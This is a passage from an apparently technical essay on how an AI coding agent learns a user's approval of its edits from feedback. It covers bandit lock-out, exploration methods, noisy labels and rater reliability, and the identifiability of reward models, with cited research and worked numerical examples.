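If approval rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as Beta(1,1) assumes, then edits refused the first time have an average approval rate of exactly one third. A Bayesian could therefore argue that the agent has done nothing wrong, because its estimate is correct on average for the group. But a quarter of those edits have an approval rate above one half, and the agent still loses all of them.

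### Incomplete learning and the hot stove effect

Economists studied this problem long before coding agents existed. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied this idea to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn how demand depends on price. Andrew McLennan later called this outcome "incomplete learning".

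So sophisticated agents can be locked out too. Rothschild's seller discounts the future, so a payoff tomorrow counts for less than one today. Trying a price that looks bad costs money now, while the information helps only later, and at some point the trial stops being worth it. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) extended this result to a general class of bandit problems.

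Harrison and colleagues also show that learning can stop while data keep arriving. In one example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 50% at a price of 1, so a seller who always charges 1 will never learn which is right, however many sales are recorded. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller who always picks the price with the highest immediate expected profit can drift towards such a price. Two modified policies avoid this drift and keep the total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the demand, below a fixed bound.

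An agent that always takes the action with the highest current estimate follows the greedy algorithm. Such an agent may never try an action because the default estimate for that action is too low. A bound in *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) implies that when a greedy Bayesian learner has two options, the probability that it never tries the one with the lower prior mean is at least the gap between the two prior means. If the coding agent starts with estimates of 80% for one kind of edit and 60% for another, the chance that it never proposes the second kind is at least 20%.

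In *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved the first general results on such failures, including for learners with independent Beta priors. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) extends the analysis to problems where feedback on one option also gives information about others. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes permanent failure with positive probability as the typical case when there is a fixed list of separate options. One exception is when situations vary enough, and rewards depend on their features in a simple enough way, that even a greedy learner ends up trying everything, though the proofs need strong assumptions.

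Psychologists and organisation theorists call the same asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) argue in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that repeating what has worked creates a bias against options that look worse at first than they are, especially risky or novel ones. People and firms may therefore seem averse to risk when they are only learning from success. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

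This can happen even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers payoffs with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learners' final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero, because an unluckily low start is followed by fewer samples that could correct it than an unusually high one. Unlike a lock-out, which is permanent, this bias vanishes if sampling continues.

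*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a better record makes an option more likely to be sampled again, and the results of an option that isn't chosen don't affect the choice among the others, every option's observed average is too low in expectation or, at best, unbiased. Suppose the agent proposes two kinds of edit once each, both with a true approval rate of 70%, and then makes a third proposal of whichever kind did better, choosing the first if they tie. By the paper's formulas, the expected observed approval rate is 62.7% for the first kind and 66.9% for the second.

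This underestimation occurs together with the overestimation in the earlier example of 100 edits, where the agent picked an edit whose approval rate it had overestimated. The edit that looks best at any moment has probably been lucky, and proposing it again will correct the estimate. Unlucky edits stay underestimated because the agent doesn't propose them.

### Optimistic defaults and forced exploration

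The simplest remedy is a generous default, but it leads to more refused proposals, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose the user approves a certain edit only 20% of the time. An agent with a Beta(4,1) prior proposes it 6.7 times on average before giving up, and she refuses 5.3 of those proposals, compared with 1.3 under Beta(1,1). If the agent asks first, she clicks "reject" four more times, but if it acts first, it could damage four more files. Even one trial is too many for an action that wipes a disk.

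No fixed amount of optimism removes the risk. To keep the chance of dropping an edit below one in a thousand, the agent needs a starting lead of 8 if the edit is approved 70% of the time, and 34 if it is approved 55% of the time. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in a much wider range of settings, any fixed level of optimism leaves some chance of permanent failure. They also find that pessimism is about as bad as no bias, but that a small share of optimists can be enough when everyone sees the same record. Many copies of a coding agent that share one log of responses could therefore leave the exploring to a few optimistic copies.

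Bandit algorithms use optimism that depends on the evidence. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) describes the standard ones. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) adds a bonus of √(C/n) to the average of an option sampled n times, where C grows with the logarithm of the planned number of rounds. Rarely tried options keep a large bonus. Thompson sampling draws a random approval rate for each option from its current Beta distribution and picks the option with the highest rate, so an option with a poor but uncertain record is still chosen occasionally.

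ε-greedy is cruder. With a small probability ε it ignores the estimates and picks at random. Suppose the coding agent has dropped a good edit after one refusal, and now proposes it anyway on 5% of occasions. It needs 2.5 such proposals on average to bring the estimate back to one half, which takes about 50 occasions. But it also keeps proposing bad edits at the same rate forever. Letting ε shrink as 1/t on the t-th occasion solves this in principle, because the proposals still add up to infinity while their share falls to zero. In practice the agent would make only about 7 forced proposals in the first 1,000 occasions and 14 in the first million.

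These methods restore convergence, but early averages are still biased. Nie and colleagues show that data collected by UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling all have the negative bias, although with the UCB variant they tested, the bias soon disappeared for the best option. An agent can measure approval rates accurately by setting aside some responses and not using them to choose what to propose next.

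### Asking before acting

The lock-out occurs only when the agent gets feedback solely on what it does. If it can ask "would you approve this?" about an edit it doesn't intend to make, its feedback no longer depends on its actions. Decoupled approval, a method designed to prevent tampering, also removes this dependence. After 20 answers about an edit that the user approves 70% of the time, an estimate that started from Beta(1,1) has only a 1.7% chance of being below one half.

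Asking first takes up her attention, since twenty questions on each of 50 kinds of edit make 1,000 prompts. As with the delivery robot, it also provides no data on when she would override an action already under way.

An agent that can ask only a few questions should choose the ones it expects to learn most from. The usual measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the approval rate. Under a Beta(1,1) prior, one answer has an information gain of 0.19 nats and moves the estimate from 50% to either 33% or 67%. Under Beta(50,50), the gain is about 0.005 nats. A strong prior that is wrong therefore tends to go uncorrected, because the agent expects to learn almost nothing by asking and uses its questions elsewhere.

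*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* builds a system around this measure. Its agent starts by labeling every action safe, the most optimistic default possible. The human's answers can overwrite this default because the agent retrains a classifier on them, whereas a Bayesian learner that started with such certainty could never revise its estimate. The agent groups situations into clusters by their features and asks more questions about clusters where recent answers contradicted its earlier predictions. It also asks about at least one situation from every cluster in each round, so no cluster drops out of the data.

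The agent also chooses the form of its questions. It weighs how much information each format has provided so far, how much effort it takes the human and how likely the human is to answer, then adds a UCB-style bonus for formats it has rarely received. In four simulated tasks, it caused about the same amount of harm as the best alternative methods, or less. Learning from approvals alone took more samples than learning from corrections, in which the human replaces a bad action with an acceptable one.

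Corrections get some of this efficiency from an assumption about untried actions. When the human steps in, the agent labels every action except the replacement unacceptable in that situation. If a coding agent did the same after a user rewrote one line, it would reject every other version of that line, including ones the user would have been happy with. The simulated humans were always accurate when they answered, so the results don't show how well the method works with a user who clicks through prompts without reading them.

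### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent instead assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar and relies on a mentor, who may be a human, to keep it from getting stuck. It assigns probabilities to a large set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its environment responds to actions. At each step, it selects world-models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%, and finds the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It then randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's result beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

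They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened, such as the deletion of the production database. One of the agent's hypotheses is that the world works as it really does until someone deletes the database, after which every reward is zero forever. Because nobody has deleted it, this hypothesis has predicted the record exactly as well as the true one, and ordinary experience can't make it less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this hypothesis, so every plan that includes the deletion has a worst case of zero.

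The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is the ratio of its catastrophic variant's prior probability to w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, keeping this bound below 5% requires β to be above 99.995%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can raise w, which lowers the β required.

A user answering approval prompts has to recognise a dangerous edit, while the mentor in this design only has to avoid doing dangerous things herself. Cohen and Hutter point out that we might trust people to do that even when they couldn't spot the danger in someone else's plan.

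Here the lock-out is deliberate, and the mentor can end it by taking the action herself. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, however good it is. The agent can still do better than the mentor by choosing better among the actions she does take. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to favour the action worth 1.

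The method has major practical limitations. The full calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of world-models, and the proofs apply only if the set contains the true model. The results on performance and deferral hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how often the agent will call on its mentor in the first year.

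## Can a learner separate a person's judgement from noise in their labels?

The methods so far estimate how often the user gives each response, including responses given by mistake. These estimates are enough to predict her next click, but after a refusal the agent may also need to know whether she objected or made a mistake. The answer depends on her label reliability, C, which is the probability that a label matches her considered judgement.

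### When more labels cure the noise

Suppose the user's considered answer to an edit is "approve", and each of her labels is wrong with probability 1 − C, independently of the others. If C = 0.8, the majority of five labels is right 94% of the time. If C = 0.6, reaching 94% takes about 60 labels. For any C above one half, the chance of a wrong majority approaches zero as she gives more labels. If C is exactly one half, the labels carry no information about her answer, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

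Taking the majority of repeated labels only works if the errors are independent. A user who rejects an edit because she misread a function name may well misread it again tomorrow. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) uses a method that treats errors as independent, but concedes in a footnote that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Twenty labels can then all repeat one mistake, and the majority converges to it. Errors from false beliefs, which a later section covers, behave the same way.

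### The Advise rule

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) worked out in *Policy Shaping* what an agent should conclude from noisy labels when it knows C, the probability that a label is correct. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about whether the action was correct, instead of converting it into a reward. They call this approach policy shaping.

Say an action has received r labels of "right" and w labels of "wrong". If the action is good, the probability of this record is proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is bad, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ʳCʷ. When good and bad are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule divides the first expression by the sum of the two. The common factors cancel, which leaves only the difference Δ = r − w:

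P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With Δ = 2 and C = 0.8, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. With C = 0.6, it is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. An agent that assumes C is 0.8 when it is actually 0.6 therefore expects 6 bad edits in every 100 with this record but gets 31. To be 94% sure when C is 0.6, the agent would need seven more "right" labels than "wrong" ones.

Because only the difference counts, Advise gives the same result for 51 "right" and 49 "wrong" labels as for 2 and 0. That is correct if C is 0.8. But a user with that reliability would almost never split her labels 51 to 49, so the split is much better evidence that the assumed C is wrong, or that the agent is treating different edits as the same. Advise can't detect either problem because it treats C as fixed.

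If the agent has its own evidence about an action, Advise multiplies the probabilities from that evidence by those from the labels. Suppose the agent estimates from experience that an edit has a 30% chance of being good. Two "right" labels from a user with C = 0.8 multiply the odds by 16, which raises the chance to 87%.

The version that Griffith and colleagues tested also assumes that the teacher considers exactly one action correct in each situation, so a "wrong" label on one action counts in favour of all the others. This assumption suits a maze better than a code review, where many edits may be acceptable.

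Advise was tested on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. On a scale where 0 is the performance of an agent without a teacher and 1 is the maximum possible, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when the teacher labelled every action correctly. The best of three rival methods, all of which converted labels into rewards, scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13, below two rivals at 0.25 and 0.17. Advise was the safest method, since its lowest score in eight tests was −0.01, while one rival fell to −2.87.

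Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. Setting C to 0.55 removed most of the benefit, because the agent then nearly ignored its teacher. Setting it to 1.0 made learning faster, but they warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. In these games, the agent could recover from bad advice by playing again and learning from the score, which a coding agent can't do if its only evidence is the user's labels.

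Cederborg and colleagues later tried Advise with 26 human teachers, who labelled recorded Pac-Man moves. They set C to 0.7. On one board, the agent averaged 462 points over 1,000 games with human labels, 444 with a simulated teacher's labels and 426 with no labels. The human teachers probably did better because the simulated one rejected any move that differed from its own winning strategy, even if the move also led to a win. The experiment didn't measure how reliable the human labels were.

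Knowing C, the probability that a label is right, doesn't recover the information that noise destroys. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces (Student Abstract)*, built C into the training of a neural network. If the network's output for an action is a probability y of being right, the predicted probability of a "right" label is yC + (1 − y)(1 − C). They tested this method on a simulated robot arm, always using the true C. With perfect labels, the arm's overall learning score was 16% higher than without feedback. With labels that were right 75% or 60% of the time, the difference from no feedback was not statistically significant.

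### What an approval rate leaves open

Advise needs C, but the user's approval rate alone doesn't reveal it. Let θ be the share of proposals that she would approve on reflection. If she is equally likely to err in either direction, her observed approval rate is

a = θC + (1 − θ)(1 − C).

This is one equation with two unknowns. An approval rate of 70% fits the careless user described earlier, who has C = 0.7 and would approve every proposal on reflection. It also fits a user with C = 0.9 who would approve 75% of proposals on reflection, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

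| Label reliability C | Proposals she would approve on reflection | Refusals that are slips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 70% | 0% |

More labels make the estimate of the 70% approval rate more precise, but they never provide evidence for one row over another. They do rule out any C between 0.3 and 0.7, because such a C could not produce so many approvals.

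If the agent learns C from some other source, it can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (a − (1 − C)) / (2C − 1).

Dividing by 2C − 1 magnifies any error in the measured approval rate by a factor of 1.25 at C = 0.9 and 5 at C = 0.6. Offsetting the fivefold magnification takes 25 times as many labels.

The same problem arises wherever people train classifiers on unreliable labels. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) aims to estimate error rates from noisy labels alone, using two assumptions. The first, standard in this research, is that the chance of an error depends on the true answer but not on the particular item. For the coding agent's user, this would mean that she errs as often on a 600-line change as on a one-line change if her considered answer to both is the same. The second is that each label is more likely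 to be given when it is correct than when any other answer is correct.

That is hard to believe, but dropping the first assumption makes the problem harder. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that error rates are unidentifiable if they vary from item to item. They assume instead that similar items have similar error rates, which helps only to the extent that the agent can tell which edits have similar error rates.

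### Test items, repeated questions and outside evidence

The most direct way to learn C is to include some test proposals whose correct answer is already known. If the user gets 90 of 100 test items right, C is between about 0.84 and 0.96 with 95% confidence. Combined with an approval rate of 70%, this puts the share of proposals she would approve on reflection between 72% and 79%. This method requires that someone know her considered answers to the test items and that she treat those items the same as real proposals. A planted bug may also be easier to spot than an accidental one.

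The agent can also ask the user the same question twice. Her two answers agree with probability C² + (1 − C)², which is 58% if C = 0.7 and 82% if C = 0.9. Repeated questions therefore distinguish users who have the same approval rate but different values of C.

Two answers per edit are no longer enough if she wrongly approves and wrongly refuses at different rates. That leaves three unknowns, and pairs of answers give only two independent numbers, such as the share of edits she approves twice and the share she approves exactly once. A third answer per edit gives the missing number. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a general proof that three independent, informative labels are enough to identify the error rates and two are not.

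A user may remember her earlier answer and repeat it, or she may make the same misreading each time. Both make her agree with herself more often, so C looks higher than it is. Repeating the question after a month reduces the effect of memory but does not correct a repeated misreading, and her considered judgement may have changed by then.

Evidence about which actions work can serve the same purpose. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Advise so that the agent estimates C from its own experience of the game. Suppose this experience makes the agent 90% sure that an action is right, and the teacher has labelled the action "right" three times and "wrong" once. The first estimate of C is then (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4 = 0.7. The agent uses this estimate to update its belief about the action, recalculates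 C, and repeats these two steps until the values settle. It then averages the results over many situations.

With eight simulated teachers whose reliabilities (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all the estimates approached the true values. The teacher with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, since an agent that has learned that a teacher is usually wrong can reverse the labels. Fixing C at 0.8 for every teacher severely hurt performance when the true value was different.

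For a coding agent, the outside evidence could be whether the tests pass. But if the user rejects an edit that passes every test because nobody could maintain the code, this method would record her objection as an error. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, suggesting that a low estimated C could indicate a fault in either the reward function or the teacher.

### Errors that depend on the action

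A single C also implies that the user is as likely to mistakenly approve a nearly perfect edit as a disastrous one. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) criticises the wider habit of modelling people as noisy but unbiased. It argues that feedback depends on the person, the context and how the interaction has gone so far.

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, let the chance of approval fall as an action gets further from the one the person prefers. In their main model it follows a bell curve:

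P(approve) = μ · exp(−(distance)² / 2σ²).

Here μ is the chance that the person approves the preferred action, and σ sets how quickly approval declines with distance from that action. With μ = 0.9 and σ = 1, the person approves the preferred action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time and an action two steps away 12% of the time. Disapproval becomes more likely with distance, and otherwise the person stays silent. The algorithm alternates between finding the preferred action that best explains the feedback and adjusting σ.

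In one experiment, 40 students taught a lamp which of ten brightness levels they liked for reading, watching videos and talking. The new algorithm needed about 6 steps per activity. Students who set the brightness themselves needed about 8, as did a method that assumed people approve only of the best level, apart from a 10% error rate. The new algorithm also did better in a second experiment, in which 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. It still outperformed the other methods with simulated teachers whose feedback didn't follow a bell curve, as long as they approved of the preferred action most often and disapproved of it least often.

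The model gets around the identifiability problem by comparing approval rates for neighbouring actions. If approval is 55% at one brightness and 90% at the next, the 55% is probably due to the brightness being slightly off, not to careless labelling. But this requires a scale on which the agent can measure the distance between actions. Brightness has one, but edits have no obvious equivalent, since two that differ by a single character may have very different effects.

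### Several raters

Other people's labels can also reveal the user's reliability. Suppose she and two colleagues, Ana and Ben, label the same edits. They share one considered judgement about each edit, and they err independently. If two raters agree in a fraction A of cases, then

2A − 1 = (2C₁ − 1)(2C₂ − 1),

where C₁ and C₂ are their reliabilities. Say the user agrees with Ana 74% of the time and with Ben 66%, while Ana and Ben agree 62% of the time. The three values of 2A − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the user's two values and dividing by the third gives (2C − 1)² = 0.64, so her C is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben, and nobody had to know the right answer to any edit.

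−0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, so there is a second solution in which the user's reliability is 0.1 and Ana and Ben are usually wrong too. Agreement can't rule this out, so the method relies on the assumption that the raters are right more often than not.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard general method for medical records. It allows any number of raters and possible answers, and each rater can have different error rates for different true answers. For approvals it works as follows:

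1. Start with a guess at each edit's chance of being good, such as the share of raters who approved it.
2. Estimate how often each rater approves good edits and how often each approves bad ones. An edit with an 80% chance of being good counts as 0.8 of a good edit and 0.2 of a bad one. Also estimate what share of all edits is good.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate each edit's chance of being good.
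4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overturn a majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that translates to code review. Suppose 20% of edits are faulty. The first reviewer flags 75% of faulty edits and 40% of sound ones, the second flags 65% and 30%, and the third flags 90% and 20%. If the first two flag an edit and the third doesn't, the weight for "faulty" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the weight for "sound" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The edit therefore has only an 11% chance of being faulty.

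Dawid and Skene's method works well even when some raters answer without looking, because those raters' labels are equally likely whatever the truth is and so carry no weight. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most raters answer this way. The method still converges to the right answers exponentially fast in that case, but majority voting doesn't converge to them.

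But it can get stuck on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, avoid this by dividing the raters into three groups and calculating the first guess from how the groups' labels relate to each other, much as in the example with Ana and Ben. They prove that the estimates then converge at nearly the best possible rate. The proof requires, among other things, that each group on average gives the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

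All of this assumes that each edit has one true answer for everybody. If Ana likes short functions and the user doesn't, the method will count their difference in taste as somebody's error. The agent can then learn what the team tends to accept, but not how reliably the user expresses her own judgement.

### When raters share their errors

Suppose Ana and Ben start relying on the same AI reviewer. Their reliabilities remain 0.8 and 0.7, and their agreement with the user doesn't change, but they now agree with each other 80% of the time. The formula for three raters then estimates Ana's reliability at 0.97 and Ben's at 0.82, while its estimate for the user falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The user is the most reliable of the three but now looks the least reliable, and collecting more labels would only make the agent more confident in this wrong ranking.

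Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence of accuracy by itself. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two raters who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly. Accurate raters can also score low on measures of agreement that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. If 95% of edits are acceptable and two independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of edits. But they would agree on 76% by chance, so their kappa is only 0.25.

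Agreement also varies greatly within a single task. When trained annotators marked which sense of a word each sentence used, their chance-corrected agreement ranged from very high for some words to no better than chance for others. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected labels from up to 25 online workers per sentence and applied Dawid and Skene's method. The method assigned most sentences a sense with high certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly.

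*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) simulates raters who share a bias, including sycophantic ones who reward whatever the agent already prefers. Dawid and Skene's method worked very well when 20% of raters were biased, but it failed once they were the majority. With 80% biased, its losses grew as fast as those of an agent that averaged all the ratings. Unlike the raters who answer without looking, biased raters agree with each other, and the method treats their agreement as accuracy.

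Ghasemi and Crowley's remedy is to check raters occasionally against facts the agent can verify. After each check, the agent multiplies a rater's weight by exp(−η × error), where η controls how strongly errors reduce the weight. Suppose biased raters outnumber truthful ones by four to one, their average error is 1 higher, and η is 0.5. After ten checks, the biased raters' combined weight is less than 3% of the truthful raters' weight. In the simulations, the agent learned the right behaviour using this method with 80% of raters biased.

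The guarantee requires truthful raters to do better than biased ones on the facts the agent checks. In one simulation, the biased raters praised a worthless "candy" square and also played down the danger of lava. The agent could verify only the lava, which was enough to expose their bias. If they had been honest about lava and misleading only about candy, the checks would have missed it. Similarly, a reviewer may be honest about failing tests and still praise every design the agent proposes.

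### Mislabelled preferences

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on pairs of responses and a rater's choice between them. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the model to favour the chosen response. It weights each pair's effect on the model by σ(−g), where σ is the logistic function and g is the margin by which the model already favours the chosen response. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the labels that look most like slips. For example, at g = −4, when the model strongly favours the rejected response, the weight is 0.98.

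Two modified versions, C-DPO and R-DPO, correct for label errors but, like Advise, must be given the error rate in advance. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that in these and three other versions, including ordinary DPO, the influence of an extreme mislabel does not fall to zero. Their version, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the weight by σ(g)^γ. With γ = 2, the weight at g = −4 drops from 0.98 to 0.0003.

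Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of mislabelled pairs without any verified labels. It assumes that fewer than half the labels are wrong and that a correct model would give the wrong ones very low probability. The second assumption may hold when a rater hits the wrong button on an easy comparison. It fails for close calls, where neither choice is improbable. The method can also count a minority's sincere preferences as errors.

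Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method by deliberately flipping labels. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the reference responses 63% of the time with Hölder-DPO and 58% with ordinary DPO. The method's estimates of the error rate were less dependable. They were nearly perfect on one set of dialogues, but on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2 and 41% with γ = 6, and someone who didn't know the true rate couldn't tell which was closer.

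With γ = 2, the method estimates that about 25% of the labels are wrong in Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used collection of human preferences between chatbot responses. Earlier studies reported a similar level of inconsistency. If raters erred independently at that rate, two of them would agree on 62.5% of pairs. Removing the suspect pairs improved the results of every training method tested.

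Many of those pairs may not be mistakes. Among the examples they read, Fujisawa and colleagues found harmful requests that a model should have refused, but both responses often supplied the information. A rater who would have rejected both still had to choose one.

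## What does the model converge to when situations are too many to count?

Every method so far needs several responses to the same kind of proposal. But a coding agent rarely proposes exactly the same edit twice, so if it kept a separate count for each edit, almost every count would be zero or one. The agent instead has to predict the user's response to a new edit from her responses to other edits with similar features.

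Suppose the agent records whether an edit touches production settings and whether it changes more than 100 lines. The user approves 95% of small development edits, 80% of large development edits and 60% of small production edits. The agent has never proposed a large production edit. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, assumes in its simplest form that each feature multiplies the odds of approval by a fixed factor. In development, the odds are 19 to 1 for small edits and 4 to 1 for large ones, so the factor for size is 4/19. Multiplying the odds for small production edits, 1.5 to 1, by this factor gives an estimated approval rate of 24% for large production edits.

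No response in the record tests the 24% estimate, which assumes that an edit's size matters equally in development and production. If the true rate is 5%, a million more responses to the other three kinds of edit will only make the agent more confident in 24%.

### Predicting the trainer's signal

TAMER, the method mentioned at the start, makes predictions of this kind. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent uses a linear model to predict this signal from features of the situation and the action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each signal, it adjusts the model's weights in proportion to the error, which is the constant-step update from earlier.

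In Tetris, the features described how placing a piece would change the board, so feedback on one board carried over to boards the agent had never seen. Nine people trained agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. Some methods without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

Knox and Stone wanted the model to rank actions as the trainer would. They didn't expect its predictions to match the trainer's real signal, since a few small updates may not move the model far enough. A correct ranking is enough for choosing an action, but an agent deciding whether to ask first needs the probability of approval. TAMER also skips moments without a signal, because the trainer may not be paying attention, so its predictions describe only the feedback people give when they respond.

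*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network that takes the screen of the Atari game Bowling as input. The image-processing layers first learned to compress and reconstruct game screens without human feedback, so the trainer's signals only had to fit the remaining layers. Each signal applied to the agent's actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent often outscored its trainer.

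Deep TAMER minimises squared error, which leads a model towards the average signal. Very different feedback profiles can share an average, as in the earlier example of two users with an average of 0.4. To recover the profile, the model has to predict the probability of each response.

### What cross-entropy recovers

The usual way to train such a model is to minimise cross-entropy, the average of the logarithmic penalty introduced earlier. If the user approves a certain kind of edit 70% of the time and the model forecasts approval with probability q, this average loss is

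−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The average loss is 0.69 at q = 50%, 0.61 at 70% and 0.76 at 90%, and it is lowest at exactly 70%. In general, it equals the unpredictability of the user's responses plus the KL divergence between her profile and the forecast, and the model can reduce only the KL divergence. The same is true with all four responses. A model that learns from thumbs up and thumbs down in this way is therefore a feedback model with two responses.

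The forecasts converge to the user's true response probabilities only if four conditions hold. The model class (the set of profiles the model can represent) must contain her true profile. The data must cover the situations that matter, because a situation that never comes up adds nothing to the loss. A low loss on the record must carry over to new edits, since a network that memorised the log could predict every past response with near certainty and still be useless for the next edit. Finally, training must find a nearly optimal fit, which is not guaranteed with a neural network.

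### What comparisons leave open

Reward models for language models usually learn from a rater's comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each response a reward r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Training minimises the cross-entropy of the rater's choices.

The predicted chance that A wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 88% for rewards of 3 and 1, and also for rewards of −3 and −5. If the user approves an edit with probability σ(r), the first pair of rewards implies approval rates of 95% and 73%, while the second implies 5% and 0.7%. More comparisons can't distinguish the two pairs, because they identify rewards only up to an additive constant.

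If every comparison stays within one prompt, each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different unknown constant. A score of 2 for a piece of code and a score of 2 for a poem may then mean different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns that the same score can correspond to different probabilities of quality on different prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) favour comparing responses to different prompts. This would determine the differences between the constants, leaving only one unknown. If approval follows the same curve σ, some approvals and disapprovals could then fix that remaining constant.

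The free constant also complicates measures of uncertainty. Researchers often train several reward models and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty. But two models can make the same prediction for every comparison while their scores differ by a constant, which is then counted as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore recommends adding a training term that pulls all scores towards zero.

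Sun and colleagues also explain why reward models can't estimate a separate score for each response. A public ranking of 130 chatbots had over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The model therefore has to predict rewards from features, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers a language model computes to represent a text.

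A neural network trained on embeddings can provably converge to the true preference probabilities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on its error shrinks like n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the embedding and s reflects how smooth and regular the true probabilities are. The error is a KL divergence with a cap on each log ratio, so a single forecast of zero can't make it infinite.

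With s = 4 and d = 10, halving the bound takes about 11 times as much data. With d = 4,096, a common length for embeddings, it takes 2¹⁰²⁵ times as much. Reward models work much better than this, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions. The theorem makes convergence plausible but gives little information about how soon it happens.

### A faster rate, where the data reach

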